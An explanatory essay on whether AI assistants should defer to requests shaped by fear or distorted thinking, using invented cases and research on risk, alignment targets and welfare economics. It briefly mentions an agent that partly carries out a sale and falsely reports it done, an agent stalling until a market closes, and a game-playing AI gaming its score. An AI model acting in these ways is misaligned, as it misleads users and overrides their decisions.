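# Should AI systems defer to preferences formed under fear or cognitive distortion?

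## Four requests and the terms of the question

An AI assistant is a program, usually based on a large language model, that answers questions in ordinary language and increasingly carries out tasks such as booking travel or trading shares. Mostly it should do what its users ask. But people also ask for things because they are afraid, or because anxiety or a mistake in reasoning has distorted what they want, and then either complying or refusing may leave them worse off. The question of when an assistant should comply is a new version of some older ones. Economists have long asked whether people's choices show what is good for them. Philosophers have asked whether a person's present wants carry more weight than the wants they would have with a clearer head. Doctors and judges have had to decide when a hospital must honor a frightened patient's refusal of treatment.

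Four invented cases make the question concrete. None describes a real person.

*The mole.* A doctor has examined Ana's mole and found it harmless. She still asks an assistant every night whether it is cancer.

*The drive.* Ben is afraid of flying. He tells a booking agent (an assistant that can reserve and pay on his behalf) to arrange a long drive instead of a flight for a trip.

*The sale.* Share prices are falling fast. Chen orders an agent with access to his accounts to sell all his retirement savings.

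*The move.* A former partner has threatened Dina. She asks an assistant to help her move to another city without leaving a trace.

| Case | Does the fear fit the facts? | Does the request repeat? | Can anyone undo it? | Who acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mole | No, going by the doctor's finding | Every night | A single answer changes little; a habit is harder to reverse | The assistant only talks |
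| The drive | Poorly: kilometre for kilometre, flying is much safer than driving | Perhaps with each trip | Yes, until Ben sets off | The agent books, Ben drives |
| The sale | In part: the fall is real, but nobody knows how long it will last | Once | Only by buying back at the new price | The agent sells |
| The move | Yes | Once | With difficulty | The assistant helps plan, Dina moves |

The strength of a person's fear is a poor guide to which case they are in. Dina may well be the most frightened of the four, and her fear best fits the facts. An assistant also usually has little to go on beyond the user's own words. Ana may not mention the doctor, and if Dina left out the threat, her message could be from someone dodging a debt.

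Waiting can also have consequences that cannot be undone, which complicates the column on undoing. If Chen's agent holds his order for a day and prices drop another tenth, he cannot get that money back either. An assistant that only talks leaves the user time to reconsider before acting, whereas Chen's agent could complete the sale within seconds of his order.

### Preference, welfare, autonomy

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another, shown in what they say or choose. Ben, for example, prefers the drive to the flight. *Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for that person. Satisfying people's preferences often improves their welfare, and much of economics has used preference satisfaction as a stand-in for welfare. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reviews the standard complaints against this practice: people base preferences on false information,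 and people in bad circumstances learn to want less.

*Autonomy* is a person's standing to run their own life, even when they run it badly. It gives a reason to do as Chen says even if the sale is a bad idea. *Paternalism* is the usual name for setting that reason aside and interfering with a person's choice for their own good.

A *distorted preference* is one that a person holds only because of a false belief, a reasoning error or an emotion out of proportion to its object. If Ben also hates airports and likes the scenery, he might choose to drive even without his fear, and then his preference is not distorted even though he is afraid. Dina's fear doesn't distort her preference either, because it is in proportion to a real threat. The definition doesn't settle what anyone should do about a distorted preference. The preference is still the person's own, and autonomy may be a reason to respect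 it.

### From a caveat to a refusal

An assistant *defers* when it lets the user's preference settle what it does. It can *honour* a request (do what the user asked), *question* it (ask, inform or challenge first, and leave the decision with the user) or *override* it (decline, or do something else). These responses lie on a continuum, and most of the practical disagreement is about the steps between them.

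At the mild end, the agent honours Ben's request with a caveat by booking the drive and mentioning that the flight is safer. Askell and Carlsmith give a programming example in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. *SIGMA* (2026) contains a model specification with much the same rule for risky requests, which is to make the risks clear and then respect the choice.

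Questioning proper puts something in front of the action. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in which the maker of ChatGPT sets out its intended model behaviour, has a worked example not far from Chen's case. A user who is sick of missing promotions wants a resignation letter and plans to quit tomorrow. Earlier conversations show that the same user is saving for a home and wants a steady income. In the reply that OpenAI approves, the assistant pauses before drafting, points out the conflict and lists other paths. OpenAI marks as a violation the reply that simply supplies a good letter. Once the user has understood the concern, though, the assistant is to respect the decision, and it must not become persistent or argumentative. (This is the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision in August 2026 that, among other changes, clarified how assistants should handle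 false or unsupported premises.)

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use assistants in practice, identifies several types of questioning. An assistant may admit uncertainty and suggest a doctor or other authority, ask what matters most to the user, or state plainly that the choice is theirs. It may also set a boundary by declining to decide for them. That last type leans towards refusal, although the assistant withholds only a verdict.

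When the assistant can act, it often questions a request by asking for confirmation or offering something easier to reverse. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to delete six months of promotional emails. The assistant proposes archiving them instead, so that the user can recover any removed by mistake, and waits for an answer. Archiving them without asking would have overridden the request, however sensible the change. An agent that sold a tenth of Chen's holdings and reported the job done would also be overriding the request, and lying about it.

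Delay can also turn questioning into deciding for the person. An agent that asks Chen to confirm has only questioned him, but if it keeps asking more questions until the market closes, it has made the decision itself.

Refusal is the furthest an assistant can go from deferring to the user, and it can be partial. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) considers an assistant as a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to act in another's interest, as a lawyer has towards a client. Such an assistant could refuse to carry out illegal or highly unethical acts and still give information that might harm the user, such as facts about vaping. OpenAI is stricter about refusals based on the assistant's own disapproval, and says its models should never refuse unless higher-level rules require it.

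Current writers disagree about where assistants now fall on this range and where they should. *Position* (2026), which argues for training assistants to serve users' well-being, criticizes many of them for treating autonomy as mere prompt-following, because they comply unless a safety rule applies and avoid giving unsolicited advice. *Positive Alignment* (2026) shares the aim of human flourishing but leaves open when an assistant may resist what a user says they want and who would have the standing to define flourishing. Tests that might be used to choose a step for a given request need more groundwork than these definitions provide.

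### What an assistant could align with

The modern discussion of that groundwork starts from a list. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asked what the goal of "alignment" should be, alignment being the effort to make AI systems behave as people want or as they should. He was working at the AI company DeepMind, and he concentrated on the simple situation of one person and one AI. Part of his question was what the AI should do if that person lacks important information or reasons badly. He considered six targets:

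1. Instructions: the AI does what I tell it to do.
2. Expressed intentions: it does what I mean it to do.
3. Revealed preferences: it does what my behaviour shows I prefer.
4. Informed preferences: it does what I would want if I were rational and had the facts.
5. Interest or well-being: it does what is objectively best for me.
6. Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

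The four cases look alike under the first items on the list and differ under the later ones. Gabriel worries that an AI system that follows instructions will take them too literally. King Midas got exactly the golden touch he asked for, and an AI system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Aligning with intentions would address that problem, but it wouldn't help with Ben or Chen, who mean exactly what they say. Ana's case is a little different, because she asks about the mole but may want a night's sleep. Gabriel grants that a clear intention can still be irrational or misinformed.

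Revealed preferences are attractive because an AI can observe them, but many different sets of goals fit the same behaviour. Ana has asked the same question on thirty nights, which fits equally well with her wanting to know whether she is ill and with her knowing the answer but wanting the relief of hearing it. Behaviour provides the least evidence about situations that rarely arise, such as the emergencies Gabriel gives as an example. Chen may have lived through one crash before this one, or none. It is also unclear why revealed preferences should have authority at all, since people choose things that harm them through ignorance, addiction or a heavy bias towards the present. They also have preferences about how other people should live, as Dina's former partner does about where she lives, and some of these preferences are malicious.

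To follow informed preferences, the AI has to pass people's behaviour through a corrective filter, which someone has to build. Dina's preference comes through more or less unchanged, since a rational Dina with all the facts would still want to disappear, though she might have a better plan. Ana's case is harder because she already has the relevant fact, so any correction must come from the word "rational". Ben's is harder still. Under the definition, he would know the accident statistics, but the definition does not settle whether he would still be terrified on the plane. Gabriel adds an objection that goes back to David Hume, that full information and good means-end reasoning are compatible with any goal, including a self-destructive one.

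Under the well-being target, the AI considers what is good for the person instead of what an imagined better self would want. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about this than about what rationality demands, and he lists goods such as health, security, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. The AI would consider Ana's sleep, Ben's safety on the road, and when Chen will need his money. But autonomy is also on the list, so an AI that overrode Chen for his own good would take away one part of his well-being to protect another.

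An AI aligned with values would consider other people as well as the user. It could still follow the user's directions within limits. Gabriel favours an approach of this sort and gives as an example John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others. Read strictly, the principle would leave Ana, Ben and Chen free to do as they wish, if we set aside the other drivers on Ben's route. Under the same principle, the AI would refuse to help Dina's former partner find her. Other principles would give other answers, and Gabriel sees the question of who gets to choose among them as a large part of the difficulty.

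*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats these options and reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against what it calls the "preferentist" approach, which includes the thesis that an AI aligned to a single person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. Taken at face value, that thesis would allow an AI to question Chen only to find out what he prefers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels, change them over time and partly form them in the interaction itself, so it is unclear which level has authority. Ana, for example, may want to ask every night partly because the assistant always answers.

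Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to balance a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy, and well-being. In one of their examples, a user says that their boss will fire them unless the code gets fixed. Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it, without being paternalistic. Askell and Carlsmith do not specify how to weigh the user's stress against the request to fix the code.

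### How comparisons train an assistant

In practice, preferences enter an assistant more mechanically, through training on people's comparisons of responses. Lambert (2025) describes the basic method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect *preference data*, which records which of two or more responses people judged better. For example, a rater might choose between a reply to Ana that repeats the doctor's finding and another that asks what is keeping her awake. The developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores responses, so that those people picked tend to score higher than those they rejected. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes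 that developers limit the size of each update to preserve the model's command of language, and that a variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly from the comparisons. The method is still used, now as part of a longer process that also includes training on problems with checkable answers. Anthropic's 2026 report on its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for instance, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's paid workers. The effect of such training on an assistant depends on who made the comparisons and their state of mind, but a record of only which reply someone picked does not include that information.

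## How fear and distorted thinking change what people want

The same person may rank two options one way when calm and the other way when frightened. Fear can make a danger seem more likely. It can also make someone give the danger more weight without changing how likely they think it is. And it can keep people away from what they fear, so they never find out it is safe.

### Beliefs, weights and learning

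Suppose Chen's shares will either gain or lose 20 per cent over the next year, and a loss matters to him twice as much as a gain of the same size. On a calm day he puts the chance of a loss at 30 per cent. The gain then counts for 0.7 × 20 = 14 and the loss for 0.3 × 20 × 2 = 12, so he keeps the shares. If fear raises his estimate to 40 per cent, the gain counts for 12 and the loss for 16, so he sells. He also sells if his estimate stays at 30 per cent but a loss comes to matter three times as much as a gain, because the loss then counts for 18 and the gain for 14.

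Chen's agent receives the same order whether fear has changed his estimate of the risk or how much he minds losing, but different replies would help in each case. Figures on how markets have recovered from past crashes are relevant only to his estimate.

Ben might believe that airliners crash often, because he remembers every crash he has seen on the news. Or he might quote the accident statistics correctly and still give more weight to the thought of a falling cabin. Fear can also narrow his attention to the flight, so that he barely considers the risks of a day on the motorway.

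The effect on learning takes longer. Each time Ben cancels a flight, he feels relieved, which makes him more likely to cancel the next one. He also misses the chance to learn that the plane would land safely and that his panic would fade before then. Peter Lovibond and colleagues found a similar effect in a 2009 laboratory study. They taught people to expect an electric shock after a signal, then stopped the shocks but gave some of them a button that supposedly prevented one. When the button was taken away, those who had used it still expected a shock, while those who never had it had largely learned that the signal was now harmless. Ana's nightly question may work like the button if each answer keeps her from learning that she could manage without it.

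Chen's case fits this pattern less well. If he sells, he will still see any recovery, because share prices are public, but he won't learn whether he could have held his shares through the fall.

### Do frightened people take fewer risks?

Much of the research on fear and beliefs builds on *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001), which compared fearful people with angry people, using both emotions they already had and emotions induced in an experiment. Fearful people gave more pessimistic estimates of risk and made more cautious choices. Angry people gave more optimistic estimates, similar to those of happy people, and made riskier choices. Bad mood alone would not explain this difference, since fear and anger are both unpleasant. Lerner and Keltner attribute it to frightened people feeling less certain and less in control than angry people, which affects their judgments about other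 things.

*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner et al., 2003) found the same contrast in a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and their plans for precautions, while anger lowered both.

In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) closely replicated three of the 2001 experiments on 780 Americans online, with only partial success. They confirmed the predicted link between emotion and optimism overall, and for good and ambiguous events, but not for bad events, which are the ones a frightened user is likely to ask about. They also did not confirm the predicted link between emotion and risky choices. The experiments measured how prone people generally are to each emotion, so they can't show whether fear makes people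 pessimistic or pessimism makes them afraid.

To test whether fear changes how much weight people give a risk, an experimenter has to keep people's beliefs about that risk constant. Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, did this with 162 professionals at a financial trade fair. Half looked at a chart of a booming stock market and answered questions about how they would invest in it, and the other half did the same for a crash. Each then divided 200 Swiss francs between a safe account and a bet with an even chance of paying two and a half times the stake, for an average return of 125 francs per 100 bet. One in five actually received the proceeds. Those who had thought about a boom bet 58 per cent of their money, and those who had thought about a crash bet 45 per cent. Everyone knew the odds, so a gloomier estimate of them can't explain the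 gap. The crash group also reported more fear. Frequent traders reacted at least as strongly as the others.

Reported fear accounted for somewhat less than half of the gap, but people are not very good at reporting fear, so Cohn and colleagues also frightened 41 students directly. Before some rounds of an investment game, they told the students that painful electric shocks might come at any moment. The students invested 7 per cent less in those rounds than in rounds with only mild shocks, and 10 per cent less once they knew more about the odds. The drop came from the threat rather than from the shocks themselves. The shocks had no connection with the investments, so the students' fear was not about losing money.

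A real crash is harder to study, because it changes people's wealth and prospects along with their feelings. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2017), in *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, surveyed clients of a large Italian bank in 2007, before the crash, and surveyed 666 of them again in June 2009. The share who wanted no financial risk rose from 16 to 43 per cent. The clients also considered an imaginary gamble, again with fixed odds, that offered an even chance of 10,000 euros or nothing. The smallest certain sum the median client would accept instead fell from 4,000 euros in 2007 to 1,500 in 2009. People who had lost nothing in the crash became about as cautious as the rest, and so did government employees, whose jobs were fairly safe. After the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, clients who had become more cautious about investing sold a net 5.2 per cent of their assets a month, compared with 2.1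 per cent for the others.

Guiso and colleagues had not measured fear in the bank's clients, so they tried to induce it in students. They asked 249 American students the bank's questions, after showing some of them five minutes of a horror film in which a man is tortured in a basement. Among students who disliked horror films, the film raised the average amount they would give up to avoid the gamble from 2,124 to 3,256 dollars. It made no difference among the other students. Fear is therefore a plausible cause of the increase, although a torture scene can disgust people as well as frighten them.

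Attempts to extend the trade-fair result have mostly failed. Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann, in *Countercyclical risk aversion*, found no effect of imagined booms and crashes on students, whose emotions did not change systematically either. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, therefore also tried stronger material in four online experiments with 1,939 people. They found no effect on risk taking, even where the material changed people's emotions, though people in a better general mood bet more. Alempaki and colleagues acknowledge that the original finding may be a fluke, an overestimate, or specific to financial professionals. The stakes in their own experiments were also low, at five dollars or less.

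Other results are even less consistent. In *Risk Preferences and the Role of Emotions*, Conte, Levati and Nardi (2018) induced fear, sadness, anger and joviality and found that all four made people less averse to risk. In *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, Masters and colleagues (2025) found that emotions from one setting affected risky decisions in another, but only among men.

The shock and film results show that fear can make people more cautious about odds they already know. They don't establish a general law, because the size and even the direction of the effect seem to depend on who is afraid and of what. So an assistant that notices Chen is afraid can't conclude that he is selling because of it.

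### The roads after September 2001

Fear can also lead people towards the greater danger, as it may lead Ben. Gigerenzer (2004), in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, argued that this happened to Americans after the 2001 attacks. People especially dread unlikely events that kill many at once. If some of those who gave up flying drove instead, road deaths should have risen. Gigerenzer estimated that they rose by 353 in the last three months of 2001, which is more than the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. Sivak and Flannagan, in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, adjusted for how road deaths had already been changing that year and estimated an increase of 1,018.

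These are national totals, which don't show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a comment on the article, objected that such a design could not test the hypothesis. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) partly addressed this in *9/11, Act II* by comparing regions. The rise in deaths varied widely between regions, and differences in how much more people drove explained that variation best. The comparison doesn't show why people drove more, since longer airport queues would also have put them off flying.

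The pattern does not hold everywhere. Spaniards avoided trains after the 2004 Madrid bombings, but Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) report in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* that neither car travel nor fatal accidents increased. What frightened people do depends partly on their alternatives. Ben's alternative is a long drive, but if he took the train instead, his fear would do him little harm beyond the lost time.

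### What calm people get wrong

Ben may misjudge what he wants even when he is calm. The economist George Loewenstein described this kind of error as part of the *hot-cold empathy gap*. In a "cold" state, people underestimate how much a "hot" one, such as fear, pain or craving, will change what they want. In a hot state, they underestimate how much the feeling is influencing them and expect to go on wanting what they want now.

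In one experiment, Loewenstein, Leaf Van Boven and colleagues offered students a small payment to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Many of those who agreed backed out when the time came. They knew all the relevant facts about the joke and the audience when they agreed, and misjudged only how afraid they would be.

Ben could make the same mistake by booking a flight on a quiet Sunday and assuring everyone that he will be fine. Chen could make it by putting all his savings into shares in a good year, sure that he would never sell in a crash. If he later panicked, his panic would partly reveal something he hadn't known about himself. During the crash, he could make the opposite mistake and assume that he will be just as frightened next month.

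### Distortions, biases and wants that resemble them

In cognitive therapy, a *cognitive distortion* is a habitual pattern of thought that misrepresents a person's situation and tends to keep them distressed. The psychiatrist Aaron Beck described such patterns in depressed patients in the 1960s. Catastrophizing means jumping to the worst outcome and treating it as likely or unbearable. Emotional reasoning means treating a feeling as proof ("I am terrified, so this plane must be dangerous"). A therapist looks for these patterns in a patient's thoughts and works with the patient to test those thoughts against the evidence.

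In decision research, a *bias* is a systematic departure from a standard of good judgment, such as the rules of probability. It need not involve distress, and researchers usually establish it by averaging many people's judgments. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, for instance, found that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This would lead even a cheerful person to overrate the danger of flying after a week of news about a crash.

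Neither term covers a *fitting* fear, meaning one in proportion to its object, like Dina's, or a stable dislike of risk. Someone who has kept their savings in government bonds for thirty years, through booms and crashes, has accepted a lower expected return in exchange for less worry, and that isn't an error. Chen's sudden order looks different because it breaks with how he has invested until now. The change suggests fear or distorted thinking but doesn't prove it. He may have retired last week, which would give him a good new reason to avoid losses.

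People can also come to want less because they have little. The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster held that people form these *adaptive preferences* without noticing, unlike a Stoic, who deliberately tries to want only what is within reach. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in rural India who lacked reliable clean water and had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. Calming such a person wouldn't change what she wants, because she isn't agitated. But fear can turn into adaptation over time. If Ben says after twenty years without flying that he never much wanted to see Japan, he may no longer feel any fear.

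A *manipulated* preference is one that someone else has produced by deceiving a person or exploiting a weakness. For example, a caller poses as Chen's bank and warns him to move his savings to a "safe account." The caller is relying on Chen's fear, which would be entirely reasonable if the story were true. Dina's former partner has also frightened her on purpose, but his threat has made her situation more dangerous, while the caller has only made Chen's situation seem more dangerous.

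### Fear as information

Dina's fear may be the best evidence anyone has. She knows how her former partner behaved before earlier outbursts, and she may react to a change in his tone that she could not explain to a police officer or type into a chat window. Research on domestic violence gives this some support. Weisz, Tolman and Saunders found in 2000 that women's own predictions helped forecast whether severe violence would recur. Women can also err by fearing too little. In research by Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues, roughly half of the women whose partners killed or tried to kill them had not recognised how much danger they were in.

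Even a fear that usually proves groundless can be worth acting on. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares fear to a smoke detector, which people set to go off too easily because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed fire. A precaution is worth taking when the chance of harm multiplied by its severity exceeds the burden of the precaution. If Dina has a one in twenty chance of a murderous attack and moving would prevent it, moving may well be right, even though nineteen out of twenty women in her position would have been safe if they had stayed.

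The same argument doesn't support Ben's precaution, because it is the more dangerous option. Whether it supports Chen's depends on when he needs the money. Selling protects him from a further fall, but he would miss any recovery. If he has to live on the savings next year, a further fall could hurt him much more than a recovery could help him.

### The dispute over what counts as a bias

Gigerenzer's work on road deaths seems to show fear leading people to choose badly, but he is also a leading critic of researchers who are too quick to call people irrational. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), he argued that researchers often see a bias where people are following a sensible rule, because the researchers have chosen too narrow a standard. For example, a surgeon can say that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation or that 10 per cent die. The two statements are logically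 equivalent, so textbooks count it as an error if patients respond to them differently. But surgeons choose their words, and a patient who hears encouragement in the first version may be picking up a real hint about what the surgeon thinks.

Gigerenzer judges a rule by whether it works in the surroundings where people use it. When the future is hard to predict, a rule that ignores most of the available information can do better than a complicated calculation. For example, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested fourteen sophisticated methods of allocating money among investments and found that none consistently beat dividing it equally. An adviser who corrected that "naive" habit might leave the client worse off.

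Kahneman and Tversky answered an earlier version of this criticism in 1996. They said they had never considered mental shortcuts generally bad, and that some errors persist even when researchers present the problems in the form Gigerenzer recommends. Much of the dispute is over which standard to apply, but the choice hardly matters in Ben's case. Avoiding anything that could kill many people at once may have been a good rule for small bands of hunter-gatherers, as Gigerenzer has suggested, but it is a bad way for Ben to choose between a plane and a car if he wants to survive the trip. In 2004, Gigerenzer proposed informing the public about this dread, which leaves the choice with the traveller.

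Chen's order is harder to judge by either standard. Nobody can tell him the odds for next month the way they can tell Ben the odds for a flight. A simple rule such as "sell when you can no longer sleep" might hurt him in most crashes but protect him in the worst one.

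## Which choices show what is good for a person

To find out whether a change makes someone better off, economists usually ask which outcome that person would choose. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), the Stanford economist Douglas Bernheim sets out three assumptions behind this practice: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, our judgments come from coherent and stable preferences, and we follow those preferences when we choose, with the aim of benefiting ourselves. If all three hold, economists can tell whether Ben is better off flying by finding out whether he would choose to fly, without first settling what a good life consists of.

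Bernheim gives two reasons for trusting people's judgment about their own lives: the lives are theirs, and nobody else can feel what they feel. Both give an assistant some reason to trust the judgment of Ben, whom it may know only from a few typed sentences.

Many economists now use surveys of happiness. Bernheim thinks the answers can help predict what people would choose but shouldn't replace choice as the standard, because so much depends on how people read the question. A guest at a party may say that wine would make her happier than soda and still choose soda because she has to drive home. People who have had a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else, yet they are often willing to pay large sums to reverse it. Questions about the future are especially tricky. If Ben says he feels terrible about the flight, he has reported his dread but not how he weighs it against a day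 on the road, as he must when he chooses.

But people's choices change with how they feel at the time. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, than those who chose after lunch. This held even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. The time of day when someone chooses seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but we can't tell from this whether the healthy choice or the unhealthy one is the mistake.

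Ben's case has the same form. He chooses to fly when he is calm and to drive when he is afraid. If each choice shows what is better for him, then flying is both better and worse for him than driving.

### What calm Ben and frightened Ben agree on

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) keep choice as the guide to welfare but drop the requirement that a person's choices all be consistent with one another. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options. The *ancillary condition* d is a feature of the situation that may affect what a person picks without changing the options, such as the wording of the question, the time of asking or the default option. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose from X under d.

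An option x is *unambiguously chosen* over an option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. In symbols, x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any (X, d) where X contains both. Analysts may exclude some situations from this comparison if they can justify it.

Suppose Ben could also take a train, and that he would choose as follows.

| Options on offer | Ben's choice when calm | Ben's choice when afraid |
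|---|---|---|
| Flight or drive | Flight | Drive |
| Train or drive | Train | Train |
| Flight or train | Flight | Train |
| Flight, train or drive | Flight | Train |

Ben never drives when he could take the train, whether he is calm or afraid, so the criterion ranks the train above the drive. It doesn't rank the flight against the drive, because he picks one when calm and the other when afraid. It doesn't rank the flight against the train either.

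This criterion is already of some use to a booking agent. If Ben asks for a drive, the agent can suggest the train without deciding whether his fear of flying is reasonable, since he would rather take the train than drive in either mood. If there is no train, the criterion gives the agent no reason to steer him towards the flight or away from it.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a circle. If the train ranked above the drive, the drive above the flight and the flight above the train, Ben could choose nothing when offered all three, because he never picks an option when one ranked above it is available. But people do choose something, so such a circle is impossible. They also prove that no other rule can rank options more finely without sometimes overruling a choice that counts. When a person's choices are consistent within each mood, as Ben's are, the rule amounts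 to giving calm Ben and frightened Ben a veto each.

The same method can put limits on how much a change is worth. Suppose that when Ben is calm, he would pay up to 90 euros extra to take the train instead of driving, but when he is afraid and barely thinking about the road, he would pay only 40. The train is worth between 40 and 90 euros more to him than the drive. If the train costs 30 euros extra, taking it is an unambiguous improvement. At 60 euros, the criterion does not rank the two options, and at 100 euros he is better off driving.

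If no choice is ever overruled, a single contrary one can remove a ranking. If Ben once chose to drive because he had just spent an hour on a train stuck in a tunnel, the train no longer ranks above driving, even if he has taken the train a hundred times. Taking more moods into account can only leave more pairs unranked. Infante and colleagues call the basic criterion "rather unhelpful" for this reason. An assistant is more likely to see too few choices than too many, because it usually sees one request made in one mood. It would need Ben's earlier bookings, or his answers to a few questions, to fill in even this small table.

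### Fear when booking and fear on the plane

The table treats fear as an ancillary condition, but fear can also be part of what Ben is choosing. Bernheim and Rangel allow for this with moods and with hunger, which affects how much good a meal does someone. They suggest asking what would stay the same if somebody else made the decision. A red car, for example, is red whoever picks it. If an agent books Ben's flight, his nerves while booking no longer matter, but he will still be terrified in the air.

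By this test, the fear Ben feels while booking is ancillary. The fear he will feel on the plane and any dread in the weeks beforehand are part of what he is choosing when he books the flight, as are the price and the legroom. An agent that compares the flight with the drive only on price, time and accident rates leaves out something that matters to Ben's welfare, even if his terror is irrational.

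### Which choice to leave out

If there is no train, someone who wants to rank the flight and the drive has to discard one of Ben's choices. If they discard the one he made while afraid, the flight ranks first. Many people would find that natural, because fear seems to have interfered with his judgment.

But there is also a case for discarding the choice Ben makes when calm. Because of the hot-cold empathy gap, he may have little idea at that point how miserable he will be on the plane. Discarding that choice would rank driving first.

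Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar conflict, in which a person chooses one thing in advance and another when the moment comes. Some would trust the earlier choice because deciding in advance protects people from lapses of self-control. Others would trust the later one because people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment and overthink it beforehand. Choices alone can't resolve this disagreement, since Ben's are the same whichever side an analyst takes. Whether the analyst recommends the flight or the drive depends on the rule for excluding some of those choices.

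Developers who build an assistant to wait until users are calm before deferring to their choices have adopted a rule about which choices show what is good for a person. The rule may be a good one for many requests, but the fact that people choose differently when they are calm is not enough to justify it.

### Bernheim's test for a mistake

By 2016 Bernheim had a more definite rule. He distinguishes *direct judgments*, about outcomes that people care about for their own sake, from *indirect judgments*, about the means of getting them. In his example, Norma chooses a yellow box because she remembers it as containing bananas, but it contains pears, and she would have preferred the apples in the red box. Her mistake is in her indirect judgment about the boxes, not in her taste in fruit.

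Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information available to them, and would otherwise have chosen another available option. Economists often define a mistake as a choice that conflicts with someone's true preferences, then infer those preferences from the choices that aren't mistaken, which is circular. Bernheim's definition avoids this because an analyst can check for a misunderstanding without first knowing the person's true preferences, for example by asking someone what they think is in a box and then letting them look.

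How the rule applies to Ben depends on how his fear affects his choice. Suppose it has led him to believe that one flight in a thousand crashes. An assistant can ask what he believes, show him the real figures and then ask whether he still wants to drive. If he now chooses the flight, his original request to drive was a mistake and shouldn't guide the booking. If he understands the figures and still wants to drive, the false belief wasn't the reason, or at least not the only one.

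Now suppose Ben knows the figures but expects to spend the whole flight in terror. Bernheim counts emotions about the future, including anxiety and fear, among the things that make a person's life go better or worse. Ben has understood what flying will be like for him, so his choice to drive stands. A calm choice to fly would fail the test if he had forgotten how bad the last flight was and would have chosen to drive if reminded, because he would have chosen on a misunderstanding. His frightened choice could also rest on a misunderstanding, if he expects his panic to last the whole flight when it would fade after take-off.

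Fear might also leave all his beliefs intact but make him give more weight to the thought of a falling cabin. In that case Bernheim would exclude neither choice, so the flight and the drive would remain unranked. He doubts that people have a complete set of "true preferences". He thinks they form an overall judgment when they need one, and may weigh the same considerations differently in different circumstances. Some distorted preferences pass Bernheim's test, because an emotion can be out of proportion to the danger without giving anyone a false belief.

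Bernheim wants evidence of a misunderstanding before a choice is treated as a mistake. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers bought less when price labels included sales tax than when the shop added it at the till. The researchers treated the purchases made without tax on the label as mistakes, although their own survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Bernheim objects that nobody had shown a misunderstanding, because the labels may instead have changed how shoppers weighed the cost.

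The distinction is not always so clear. One of his plainest examples of a mistake is the American visitor to London who steps into the road after looking only to the left. The visitor knows that British traffic comes from the right but fails to use that knowledge. Ben may likewise know that driving is more dangerous but not think of it while he pictures the plane going down. It is hard to tell from outside whether he has overlooked the danger or considered it and given it little weight. An assistant can at least mention the danger and see whether he changes his mind.

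Chen's order is harder to check against the facts, because nobody knows the odds of a further fall. In an example from Bernheim, Norma would pay 60 dollars for a security that pays 100 dollars if she passes a physics test. Nobody knows her true chance of passing either, but she says she has passed 70 per cent of her earlier science tests, when the real figure is 90 per cent. Once reminded of this, she would pay 80 dollars. If further questions turn up no other error, 80 dollars is the better guide to what the security is worth to her.

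Chen's agent could do something similar without making a forecast. It could ask him what happened to his savings in the last crash, or what share of them is in the market now, and correct him if he is wrong. If he still wants to sell, the agent has found no mistake. If he regrets the sale a month later, that wouldn't prove he had made a mistake either. Bernheim accepts "I forgot there were pears" as evidence of a mistake because it identifies the misunderstanding. He doesn't accept a bare wish to have chosen differently, which may only mean that the person's judgment has changed.

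In applying his rule to policies that encourage saving, Bernheim imagines someone working through the decision with an expert who explains the consequences without recommending anything. He would use the choices people make after such a session as the standard. A chatbot could offer something close to that session to anyone who is about to sell their savings.

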